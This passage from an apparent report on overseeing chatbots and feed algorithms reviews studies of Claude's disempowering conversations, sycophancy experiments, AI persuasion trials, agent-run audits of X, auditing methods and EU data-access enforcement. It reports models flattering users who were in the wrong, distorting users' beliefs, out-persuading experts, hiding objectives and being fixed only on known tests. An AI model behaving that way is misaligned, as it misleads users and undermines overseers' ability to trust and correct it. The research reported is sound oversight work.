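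Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings could therefore alert a company to some harm that users come to regret, but a company relying on them would mistake harm that users never recognise for success.

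These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. To see how such preferences might affect training, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so on these prompts the reward model did not reproduce the bias in the raw ratings but gave little protection against disempowering answers.

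### How far can the rates be trusted?

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe reality distortion, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate of 1 in 1,300. The first filter erred in the other direction, missing about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

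The study also has no comparison group. If a user arrives convinced that his neighbours are spying on him and leaves still convinced, researchers cannot tell from the transcript whether he would have been as convinced without Claude.

The same problem affects the trend over time. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations, particularly from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those topics. The rise might come from new models, users becoming more willing to discuss their troubles, or a change in who clicks the thumbs buttons. For instance, fewer people may rate conversations to complain about basic mistakes as models make fewer of them. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

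They published their prompts and rating scales, so another provider could run the same analysis on its own chatbot. Outsiders can do so only with a provider's cooperation. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers chose the questions, a Claude model answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Their contracts let them publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, but the company kept the right to review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that could help people misuse Claude.

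This arrangement lets outsiders ask new questions, but the company still controls access. It is also difficult to do well, because a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories. The outside teams therefore first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose text they could read. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

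### A month with different versions of ChatGPT

Randomised trials allow comparisons that logs alone cannot provide. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Surveys measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or harmful use.

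At equal daily use, people who used either voice version ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. The survey scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, and the estimated effects were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their topics freely.

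Random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are similar when people are compared at equal amounts of use, because the chatbot's version affected how long they talked. The average was 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who talked for six minutes by text may therefore have been unusually keen, while six minutes was typical for someone using the voice.

In the most alarming result, participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, so longer use may have made them lonelier, or those who became lonelier that month may have turned to the chatbot more. Randomly assigning daily limits would help distinguish between these explanations.

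Loneliness and time with other people also fell slightly on average across the whole trial. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Their trial can compare versions of ChatGPT, but it cannot show the effect of using ChatGPT compared with not using it.

The trial also gives a reason not to infer effects from transcripts alone. When the researchers used language models to classify the chatbot's messages, the text version was rated the most supportive, with empathy in 47% of messages compared with 29% for the neutral voice. A monitor that scored only the messages would therefore have ranked text above voice, but voice users had better survey results at equal use. Outsiders could run a similar trial without a company's logs, but they would need their own way to control the chatbot and record its use. Four of the trial's 11 researchers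 worked at OpenAI, and the trial tested only OpenAI's product.

### Does agreement make people less willing to apologise?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the behaviour behind the GPT-4o episode more directly. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer of every post to be wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not wrong in 51% of cases.

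Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how people whose AI agreed with them differed from the others.

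| Participants' rating afterwards | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| The reply was of high quality | +9% | +9% |
| I would use this AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

In the live conversations, the model's agreement raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale. Users described the agreeing and disagreeing models as "objective" and "fair" about equally often. A user survey would therefore not have revealed the problem to the company, even if it had asked about bias. In the transcripts, however, the agreeing model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An overseer could count how often it did so without deciding who was right.

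The size of the effect depends on an unusual baseline, because the second model was instructed to call the user's actions unacceptable rather than give balanced advice. Some of the gap may come from people giving way to criticism, and a third group with a neutral model would show how much. Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeing model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the agreeing side of the comparison is realistic.

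The experiment is also limited because participants reported their intentions minutes after the conversation, and nobody recorded whether they later apologised. Another limit is that the conflicts in the live experiment were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The design is easy to repeat because the data, code and materials are public. In the later version in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model again reduced willingness to take responsibility.

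### Persuasion as a measure of what a chatbot could do

Cheng and colleagues studied a model that pushed people further in a direction they already favoured. Persuasion experiments measure whether a model can move people towards positions they did not already favour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by a team that includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports four such experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

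The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems kept their advantage even after the experts used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. The researchers attribute the advantage to the amount of information an AI can supply quickly. When they limited an AI to human speed and message length, the coached experts could match it.

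That last result is useful to an overseer because message length and speed are easy to log and change. But the comparison limited both at once, so it does not show which matters more. A long reply is also not evidence of manipulation, since its information may help someone reach a better-founded opinion. Persuasiveness does not depend only on truth, so an overseer would have to check separately whether a message is true.

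Like performative power, persuasiveness measured in an experiment shows what a system could do. It does not show how often ordinary chatbots try to change people's minds, or whether they succeed when users ask for a recipe or a cover letter. Independent researchers can run these experiments without any company's logs if they have access to a capable model and can pay enough participants, though champion debaters are harder to recruit.

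### Counting rare harms in a randomised test

Experiments on hundreds of people can measure effects on typical users but are too small to study rare ones. If severe reality distortion occurred at the rate found in Claude's logs, an experiment with 800 conversations would contain fewer than one case on average. A provider could compare much larger groups by running the log classifier on both sides of an A/B test. If OpenAI had done this with a measure of sycophancy in April 2025, it would have had another result to consider besides users' enthusiasm for the new model.

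The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,300, at the 5% significance level, a provider would need about 31,000 conversations in each group. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 2.2 million in each group. Both figures assume that conversations are independent, and would be higher if the same people appeared repeatedly. A classifier that measured milder cases would need far fewer conversations, because these cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type of distortion. However, mild sycophancy may not predict severe harm.

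The two groups would also need the same classifier and a similar mix of users. Even then, a difference would show only that one version produced more risky conversations. To find out what happened to the users, researchers would need follow-up surveys, or interviews of the kind Sharma and colleagues recommend.

### Is it acceptable to monitor private conversations?

About 1 in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and some users wrote about abuse or suicidal thoughts. People may tell a chatbot such things because they expect no one else to find out. They can reasonably object to a company classifying their distress for a purpose they did not choose. A company could also misuse the results by identifying its most dependent users and selling them more instead of helping them.

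Aggregation, or releasing only totals and summaries, partly addresses this objection. In Anthropic's pilot, no outside researcher read a conversation, and Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data the company shared. But software still reads and labels what people wrote, and the audit does not determine what a company may do with its own records. Aggregation also makes the monitoring harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying text, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some summaries did not match the conversations they described.

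Researchers can examine conversations more closely when users consent. The people in the trials had agreed to take part, and Cheng and colleagues told theirs afterwards that the experiment had determined the AI's stance. In ordinary use, consent can be much less informed. Clicking a thumbs button on Claude shares the full conversation with Anthropic, and a user who likes the last reply may not be thinking about the earlier messages. Requiring consent also changes the sample, because the people most dependent on a chatbot may be the least willing to let researchers see their conversations. A user also cannot consent for a partner or relative whose messages they have pasted in.

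Aggregated counts from a classifier can estimate how common a pattern is among all users, and collecting them is less intrusive than reading users' conversations. A smaller group of volunteers could let researchers read their conversations and answer questions some weeks later, which would reveal the classifier's mistakes and some of the pattern's consequences.

Slow changes in a user are the hardest to detect, because an overseer can see them only by linking that person's conversations over months. Anthropic suggests that studying individual users this way could help it respond to sustained patterns that its present safeguards may miss. It normally keeps Claude conversations for a limited time, which protects privacy, but this meant that Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations, which are less representative, for their historical analysis. Aggregating the data does less to address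 privacy concerns here, because the company would first have to keep a long personal history for each user. This strengthens the case for explicitly asking people whether they are willing to be followed over time.

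## How can outsiders audit a recommender system without its operator's help?

The outside teams that studied Claude's conversations depended on Anthropic for every answer. Auditors of a feed depend less on its operator, because anyone can open an account on X or YouTube and record what appears. The conclusions they can draw depend on whose feed they record and how much they control about that user.

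### Five ways to look in from outside

The simplest method is scraping, in which software collects posts or search results from a platform's pages. It gathers a lot of material cheaply, but pages that look the same to everyone reveal little about what the platform selects for each person.

In a sock-puppet audit, auditors run their own accounts in place of real users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual steps: auditors choose a question, turn it into user profiles and sequences of actions, and then analyse what the accounts receive. To find out whether a video app shows more dieting videos to girls than to boys, for example, they could create two sets of accounts that differ only in declared gender and have them all watch the same videos. Past sock-puppet audits mostly covered a few platforms, Western countries and content in English,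 and often simulated users too simply. Stravato Emes also warns that small differences in session length, or in the content used to start an account off, can lead researchers to different conclusions about the same platform.

Data donation, in which users hand researchers their own records, provides real histories, but the platform decides what the records contain. TikTok's exports list links and times without the videos, so once a link expires, researchers cannot find out what the user saw.

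Software on a user's own device can record what appears on the screen directly. In Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project, volunteers used a browser extension to report recommended videos they regretted watching. The Markup, a news organisation, paid a panel of Americans to use its Citizen Browser, which captured what Facebook showed them. Stravato Emes credits both projects with revealing patterns that researchers could not see through the platforms' own data tools. But the researchers did not control the participants' habits and histories, so almost anything about two people could explain a difference between their feeds.

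Auditors can also read source code, if the operator publishes it. X has released parts of its recommender's code more than once. One release showed that about half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere. Readers still could not tell which posts a given person would see, because that also depends on the trained model's weights and on live data. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which works from a partial codebase, therefore lists the points where the audit could go no further.

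| Method | What auditors observe | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Content on the pages they visit | Which pages to collect, and when |
| Sock-puppet audit | Feeds of invented users | Profile and behaviour |
| Data donation | Whatever the platform recorded and exports | Whom to ask |
| Browser extension | Real users' screens | Whom to recruit; sometimes the order of posts |
| Published code | Design of the system | Nothing in the running system |

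Auditors sometimes train a stand-in model to imitate a recommender's recorded outputs, then examine the stand-in. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated The Markup's audit of Amazon's product recommendations and found many stand-ins that imitated Amazon's system about equally well but seemed to rely on different factors. A company could discredit such an audit by choosing another of these stand-ins. The paper's method avoids this ambiguity by explaining the recommendations from recorded inputs and outputs, without a stand-in or new queries.

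### 1,120 invented users on X

Sock puppet accounts usually follow scripts, such as "watch every video about guns". This makes it hard to tell whether the platform is reacting to who a user appears to be or to what the user does. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by having a language model, GPT-4o, run the accounts.

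The researchers wrote 14 personas, combining demographic details from US census data with political types from a Pew Research Center survey. Each persona had 80 accounts, divided at random into four groups of 20. In one group, the profiles matched the persona. In each of the others, the researchers changed one thing that X could see or infer: age (through the date of birth), gender (through the display name) or location (through the internet address). The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so an account with an older birth date did not act older.

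For each persona p and each change k, the researchers wanted to know:

τ(p,k) = E[Y | C = k, π_p] − E[Y | C = 0, π_p]

Here E means the average, and C is the account's profile, with 0 for the unaltered one. π_p is the persona's policy, its rule for reacting to posts. Y is how much larger the share of a certain kind of post, such as toxic posts, was in the account's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. τ is how much that gap would change if X received a different age, gender or location for a user who behaved by the same rule. In an audit that compared real 25-year-olds with real 55-year-olds, π could differ along with C.

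The agent follows a fixed rule, but its actions depend on what X shows it. If X shows different posts to an account with an older birth date, the agent will like different posts, and X will respond to those likes. The effect of the birth date includes these later responses.

The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each was scheduled to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time in X's algorithmic feed and half in the chronological one. For every post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures, only about one post per scheduled session. Temporary account locks caused some of this shortfall, and the researchers found no sign that it affected one profile group more than another.

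The next table shows how much more or less common each type of post was in the algorithmic feed. The changes are relative, so a 39.2% rise in toxic posts means their share of the feed rose from 3.9% to about 5.4%.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change, all personas | Change, left-leaning personas | Change, right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
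| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Right-leaning posts became more common for both political groups, so X was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with. Toxic posts became more common only for left-leaning personas. Because the changes are relative, part of that difference could be explained if those personas had fewer toxic posts in their chronological feeds.

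X had also influenced the chronological feed that served as the baseline, because the agents had chosen whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts before the experiment. The two feeds draw on different accounts, so the percentages describe the whole effect of switching feeds rather than the effect of ranking alone.

### When the average hides the effect

Averaged over all personas, changing the age, gender or location had almost no detectable effect. Of 18 average effects (three changes, each tested on six measures), two were significant at the 5% level. With an older birth date, the algorithm added 0.8 percentage points more toxic content, and with a more urban location, it added 1.6 points less polarising content. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

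The average effects were near zero because the same change moved content in one direction for some personas and in the opposite direction for others. For all six measures, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the changes had no effect on any persona. An auditor who reported only the averages might have concluded that X did not treat people differently by age or gender.

However, the study does not show which personas X treats differently. It produced 252 separate estimates, one for each combination of persona, change and measure, and 26 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 13, so perhaps half of the 26 are false positives, and there is no way to tell which ones. Each estimate compares only 20 accounts with 20 others, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

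### Do the agents behave like people?

Morosini and colleagues argue that their comparison between profiles requires only that the agents follow the same rule in every group and act realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. If GPT-4o likes too many angry posts, it does so in all four groups, and the excess cancels when the researchers subtract one group's results from another's.

This holds if the excess adds the same amount everywhere, but not if X responds to a user's age only in combination with behaviour that the agents lack. For example, a person might stop scrolling to look at a photograph, but the time an agent spent on a post depended on how long GPT-4o took to process it. The agents also had instructions to act on at least one in every five posts. All the accounts were new, so X may have relied on their profiles more than it would for an account with ten years of history.

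The objection is stronger against the table of feed differences. GPT-4o's habits affected the data X gathered on each account, and nothing cancels out that effect. If GPT-4o, playing a progressive, opened the replies to outrageous posts more often than real progressives do, the 80.3% rise in toxic posts would partly reflect GPT-4o's own habits. In the *Nature* experiment on X, which used real people's feeds from 2023, conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, reassuringly close to the agents' 23.3%. The finding about toxic posts has no such check, but researchers could provide one by recording the feeds of a few hundred volunteers alongside the agents'.

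### Would the feed change anyone's decisions?

Morosini and colleagues measured what X showed, without a rule for how much difference is too much. An earlier line of work proposes one. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, start from the idea that a difference between two feeds matters if it would lead people to make different decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. They designed a test for rules of the form "the system should treat these two users similarly". Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, adapted it to compare a user's feed with a baseline feed, such as a chronological one or a random draw from accounts the user follows. The later version works as follows:

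1. The auditor describes a user, who can be invented, and has the platform's software produce both the normal feed and the baseline feed for that user.
2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds, so that the test treats them alike.
3. For each feed, the auditor estimates a set of numbers, θ, that describe the kind of content it draws on, such as the average political leaning of its posts and how much they vary.
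4. The platform fails if the two estimates, θ₁ and θ₂, are too far apart:

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ I (θ₁ − θ₂) > (2/m) × χ²

In this formula, m is the number of posts in each feed. I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a post reveals θ, and the auditor calculates it at both estimates. χ² is a standard statistical cut-off that depends on α and on how many numbers θ contains. α is the accepted risk of failing a platform whose two feeds come from the same source.

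Suppose θ is just the average political leaning of the posts, leaning has a known standard deviation of 1, and each feed has 30 posts. Then I = 1. With α at 1%, the cut-off is 6.63, and the right-hand side is 2/30 × 6.63 = 0.44. The platform fails if the two feeds' averages differ by more than the square root of this, about 0.67. If the standard deviation were 2 in both feeds, I would fall to 1/4 and the permitted gap would double to 1.33.

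Because the auditor never observes a decision, Cen and Shah imagine the "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed as closely as the statistics allow. They argue that if even this user would not learn anything reliably different from the two feeds, nobody's decisions should differ noticeably, because other people are more stubborn or pay less attention. The argument requires θ to include everything that affects decisions. The test also treats posts as independent draws, so it ignores their order, although a frightening post at the top of a feed may have more effect than the same post at the bottom.

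Passing the test means only that the auditor could not tell the feeds apart. In the example, a platform whose algorithm shifted the true average by half a standard deviation would still pass about three-quarters of the time for any one user. A shift that is undetectable in 30 posts could matter to someone who sees it every day. Lengthening the feed to 300 posts makes the test stricter by shrinking the permitted gap from 0.67 to 0.21.

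A regulator would have to use judgement to specify four things: the users to test, the baseline, the features that θ describes, and α. If the regulator tests 100 users at an α of 1%, a platform that fully complies has a 63% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent, so α has to shrink as the number of users grows. A baseline that draws on followed accounts will include conspiracy theories for people who follow conspiracy theorists, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. It will also include any accounts that people followed because the algorithm promoted them.

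The platform's loss from the test is the difference in reward (such as revenue) between its best possible feed and its best feed that passes. Cen and Shah prove that this loss can be zero. If revenue depends on the average leaning of the posts but not on their variety, the platform can keep its preferred average and add variety until the test can no longer detect the gap. They present this as a benefit because users see more perspectives, but a platform can also pass this way without removing the slant. A fixed baseline leaves less room for this. In simulations by Cen and colleagues, a little extra variety helped the platform pass only while its feed stayed fairly close to the baseline. The platform would also lose more if users disliked the added posts and left.

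The test needs the operator's help, although it does not require access to the algorithm's code or to personal data. The auditor must be able to run the platform's software on any invented user and get both feeds at once. Outsiders with sock puppets cannot do this, because they have to build up each history on the live platform, as Morosini and colleagues did over 24 days, and cannot rerun it with a different age.

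*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) describes a statistical procedure for monitoring a feed's harmful influence on what users learn, with real-time enforcement. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) deals with platforms that adapt once they know what the auditor measures. For instance, if an audit counts videos with "diet" in the caption, a platform could show teenagers the same videos with different captions. The paper proposes that auditors publish which changes in presentation they will consider and how they handle disagreement among the people who judge those changes. It does not model a platform that lobbies over the audit protocol itself.

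### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only supply inputs and see outputs will miss too much. The argument concerns AI systems in general. No auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's outputs on those tests without correcting the underlying fault. Auditors also cannot examine the system's components separately, so when they find a fault, they can say little about its cause or how to repair it.

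Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which includes the model's internal numbers and the ability to retrain it. For example, a chatbot may adjust its answers to a user's politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which it didn't. White-box access would let the auditor check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics, without which the model could not adjust its answers to them. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have access to documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. Auditors could work at the company's premises or through software that runs their analyses without letting them copy the model.

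*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum for an audit. A model's training data, training methods and design are indirect evidence of its behavior, because the same ingredients can produce models that behave differently. Testing the finished model shows its behavior directly. The same test can also be used on competing systems and repeated after an update, and it reveals few trade secrets. Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states a claim in advance and decides how much evidence would refute it.

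The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and that some audits need more access. Their example is the extra weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions, which would have been obvious from the ranking formula but hard for an outsider to work out using test accounts.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. "X shows this persona more toxic posts in its algorithmic feed than in its chronological one" is a claim about outputs, so an auditor can settle it with enough well-designed observations. The model's internal numbers alone would not settle it, since a feed also depends on what people are posting. "X never discriminates by age" is much harder to support from outside. An auditor who finds no failures in 3,000 random tests can be 95% confident that the failure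 rate on inputs of that kind is below about 0.1%, but the system could still fail on a rare combination of traits that the tests did not include.

Few experiments have so far compared levels of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with the model's internal numbers and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. In another study it cites, deception detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs. The paper adds that auditors can also be short of data or computing power, so a regulator with a fixed budget has to ask whether an auditor would benefit more from greater access or from more tests.

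## What must platforms show to researchers, auditors and regulators?

EU law now requires large platforms to give outsiders some access. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law firm Slaughter and May counted 28 of these services after three were added in August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

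### Who can see what

Under Article 34, a platform must assess the systemic risks of its service, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. The assessment must cover whether and how the design of its recommender system influences these risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective countermeasures. Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, and platforms must publish both the risk assessments and the audit reports.

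*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the two routes to data that Article 40 gives researchers. Since 2023, paragraph 12 has entitled them to publicly accessible data on the platform, in real time where technically possible. They don't have to belong to an institution or live in the EU, but they must be independent of commercial interests, protect personal data and use the data to study systemic risks in the EU. Paragraph 4, which came fully into effect in October 2025, covers non-public data and sets stricter conditions.

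| Provision | What it makes visible | Who sees it | Who controls the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 34 and 35 | Risks the platform has identified, and its countermeasures | Commission and public | The platform, which writes the report |
| Article 37 | Whether the platform meets its duties | Auditor; public through the auditor's report | The auditor, who decides what is possible to assess |
| Article 40(12) | Public posts and other public data, in bulk | Eligible researchers | The platform, which handles applications |
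| Article 40(4) | Non-public data | Vetted researchers | National regulators, which handle applications |
| Commission investigation | Internal documents and data | Commission | The Commission |

The platform controls two of these five views, so outsiders who rely on those two need a way to check what the platform has left out.

### What TikTok's risk report leaves out

Isola examined TikTok's risk report for 2025. In it, the company acknowledges that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm their wellbeing even when every video follows the rules. TikTok calls such videos "Concentrated Content", while critics call the resulting pattern a rabbit hole.

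In the report, TikTok groups this risk with others, including long hours of use and comparison with other people, and rates the whole group "Medium-High" before countermeasures and "Medium" after them. The report contains little information about how often the feed follows one video with similar ones, whether the later ones are more extreme, or whether such sequences keep people watching longer.

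TikTok's main countermeasure is dispersion, which uses models to avoid recommending similar videos in a row. The company does not state how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals does not measure whether it works. TikTok reports how many people use its tools for adjusting their feeds, but not what effect the tools have.

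View totals are not enough to distinguish a passing trend from rabbit holes. Suppose permitted videos about strict dieting get 10,000 views in one week. Those views could come from 1,000 people watching ten videos each or from 100 people watching 100 each. In both cases, the public view counts are the same and the platform removes nothing. Only the sequence of videos that each person received would distinguish the two cases, and that sequence is not public.

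An inadequate risk assessment can itself break the law. The European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess its risks properly, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Where the yearly audits go blank

An independent auditor could in principle notice such gaps. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes auditors who contradicted the companies. AliExpress, another marketplace, rated the risk of fraud on its platform "very low", but its auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit products were effective enough. FTI also rejected Pornhub's reasons for not verifying ages across its site and rated it non-compliant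 on protecting minors for the second year running. The auditor had identified the problem, but this had not led the company to correct it.

In 2026, however, many auditors gave no verdict on areas that regulators were already investigating. KPMG said it could not assess TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content because of such investigations. Deloitte left out seven risks at the fashion marketplace Shein, some of them about how the company explains its recommender systems and lets users change them. The auditors argued that regulators had more detailed information than auditors could obtain.

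It is reasonable to withhold an opinion for that reason, but this leaves the public without one on the areas that regulators suspect most. The gap can last for years. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024, and most of it was still unresolved at the end of 2026.

The reports have also become harder to compare from year to year. Meta combined its reports on Facebook and Instagram, which cut the number of pages by 45%, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing and several others also changed their internal measures. Such changes can prevent an overseer from telling whether a countermeasure reduced a risk, because that requires the same measure before and after it.

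### Why did X turn away so many researchers?

The first fine under the Act, which concerned X and data that was already public, shows how a platform can formally offer access while granting very little. Researchers can read public posts one by one, but to study an election they may need millions of them. That requires an API, an interface through which software can request data in bulk.

Marsh and Seiling describe what the Commission found in X's internal documents. For five months after the duty took effect in 2023, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. It later had three part-time employees assessing them. The Act requires access "without undue delay", but X sometimes took more than a month to reply. It gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions, and sometimes asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

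X also interpreted the eligibility rules narrowly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of a researcher in the United States who wants to study how propagandists try to influence elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have turned this person down for living outside the EU, while also arguing that the project was about how bad actors use X rather than how X is designed, and that it was not exclusively about the EU. The Commission rejected this interpretation.

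X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024. Marsh and Seiling found this figure in a version of the Commission's decision with most of the other figures redacted. They attribute it to that month only, though other accounts of the case present it as X's general acceptance rate. A low rate could also mean that many applications were poor. The evidence about X's procedures and rules is therefore more informative than the percentage.

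The Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for restricting access to data. It found fault with X's eligibility rules, its review process, its limits on the amount of data, and its ban on independent collection, including scraping. It found no breach in how long access lasted. X had pointed rejected applicants to its paid service, where comparable access cost at least $5,000 a month. The Commission decided that charging researchers in this way unlawfully restricts their use of public data.

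Other platforms faced the same complaint as X. In October 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had issued preliminary findings against four platforms over researchers' access to data (EU Reporter, 2025).

### The Berlin ruling

Fining a platform does not give a researcher the data in time for an election, so Democracy Reporting International (DRI), which studies online debate around elections, went to court. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case from the applicants' side.

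DRI lost its first case, about elections in Germany, because it had waited too long to sue. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who treat the matter as urgent themselves, which usually means acting within one or two months. For a project on the Hungarian elections, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A lower court in Berlin ruled it had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to give it access through the API, without a limit on quantity, until 30 June.

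X had argued that only individuals could count as researchers, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court rejected both arguments. It also ruled that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce in court without waiting for the Commission to act.

The Berlin court's decision on jurisdiction may matter just as much in practice. Plaintiffs usually have to sue a company where it has its European headquarters. For X and most other large platforms, that is Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The court treated the refusal of data as a tort (a civil wrong), for which people may be able to sue in their own country. Other German courts often follow such rulings but do not have to, and courts elsewhere in the EU may decide differently.

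### X's promises of July 2026

After rejecting X's first proposals, the Commission accepted a revised set on 15 July 2026. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) lists three commitments. X must state in its terms of service that eligible researchers may scrape public data. It must process applications faster, with fewer unnecessary questions, and stop excluding eligible researchers "in error". It must also give them free API access in generous volumes.

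The promise about scraping helps outside auditors most directly, because it removes a contractual threat and does not depend on X approving an application. Samuel doubts whether X's other commitments will last. X made the commitments to avoid daily penalties, and the Commission has published little about the new vetting process or its deadlines. A tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms contained no cases in which X had granted access directly. X is also challenging the decision in court, and if it succeeds, researchers could lose the legal basis for access.

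Samuel is not a neutral observer, because he writes for a publication that belongs to a coalition of researchers seeking to take part in that court case. But he proposes a fair test, in which researchers submit applications and record what happens. This would in effect be an audit of the remedy, and the oversight loop needs that audit as its second observation.

### What did the Commission find in TikTok's feed?

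The Commission's case against TikTok covers the effects of the feed as well as access to data. The Commission has issued two sets of preliminary findings on those effects.

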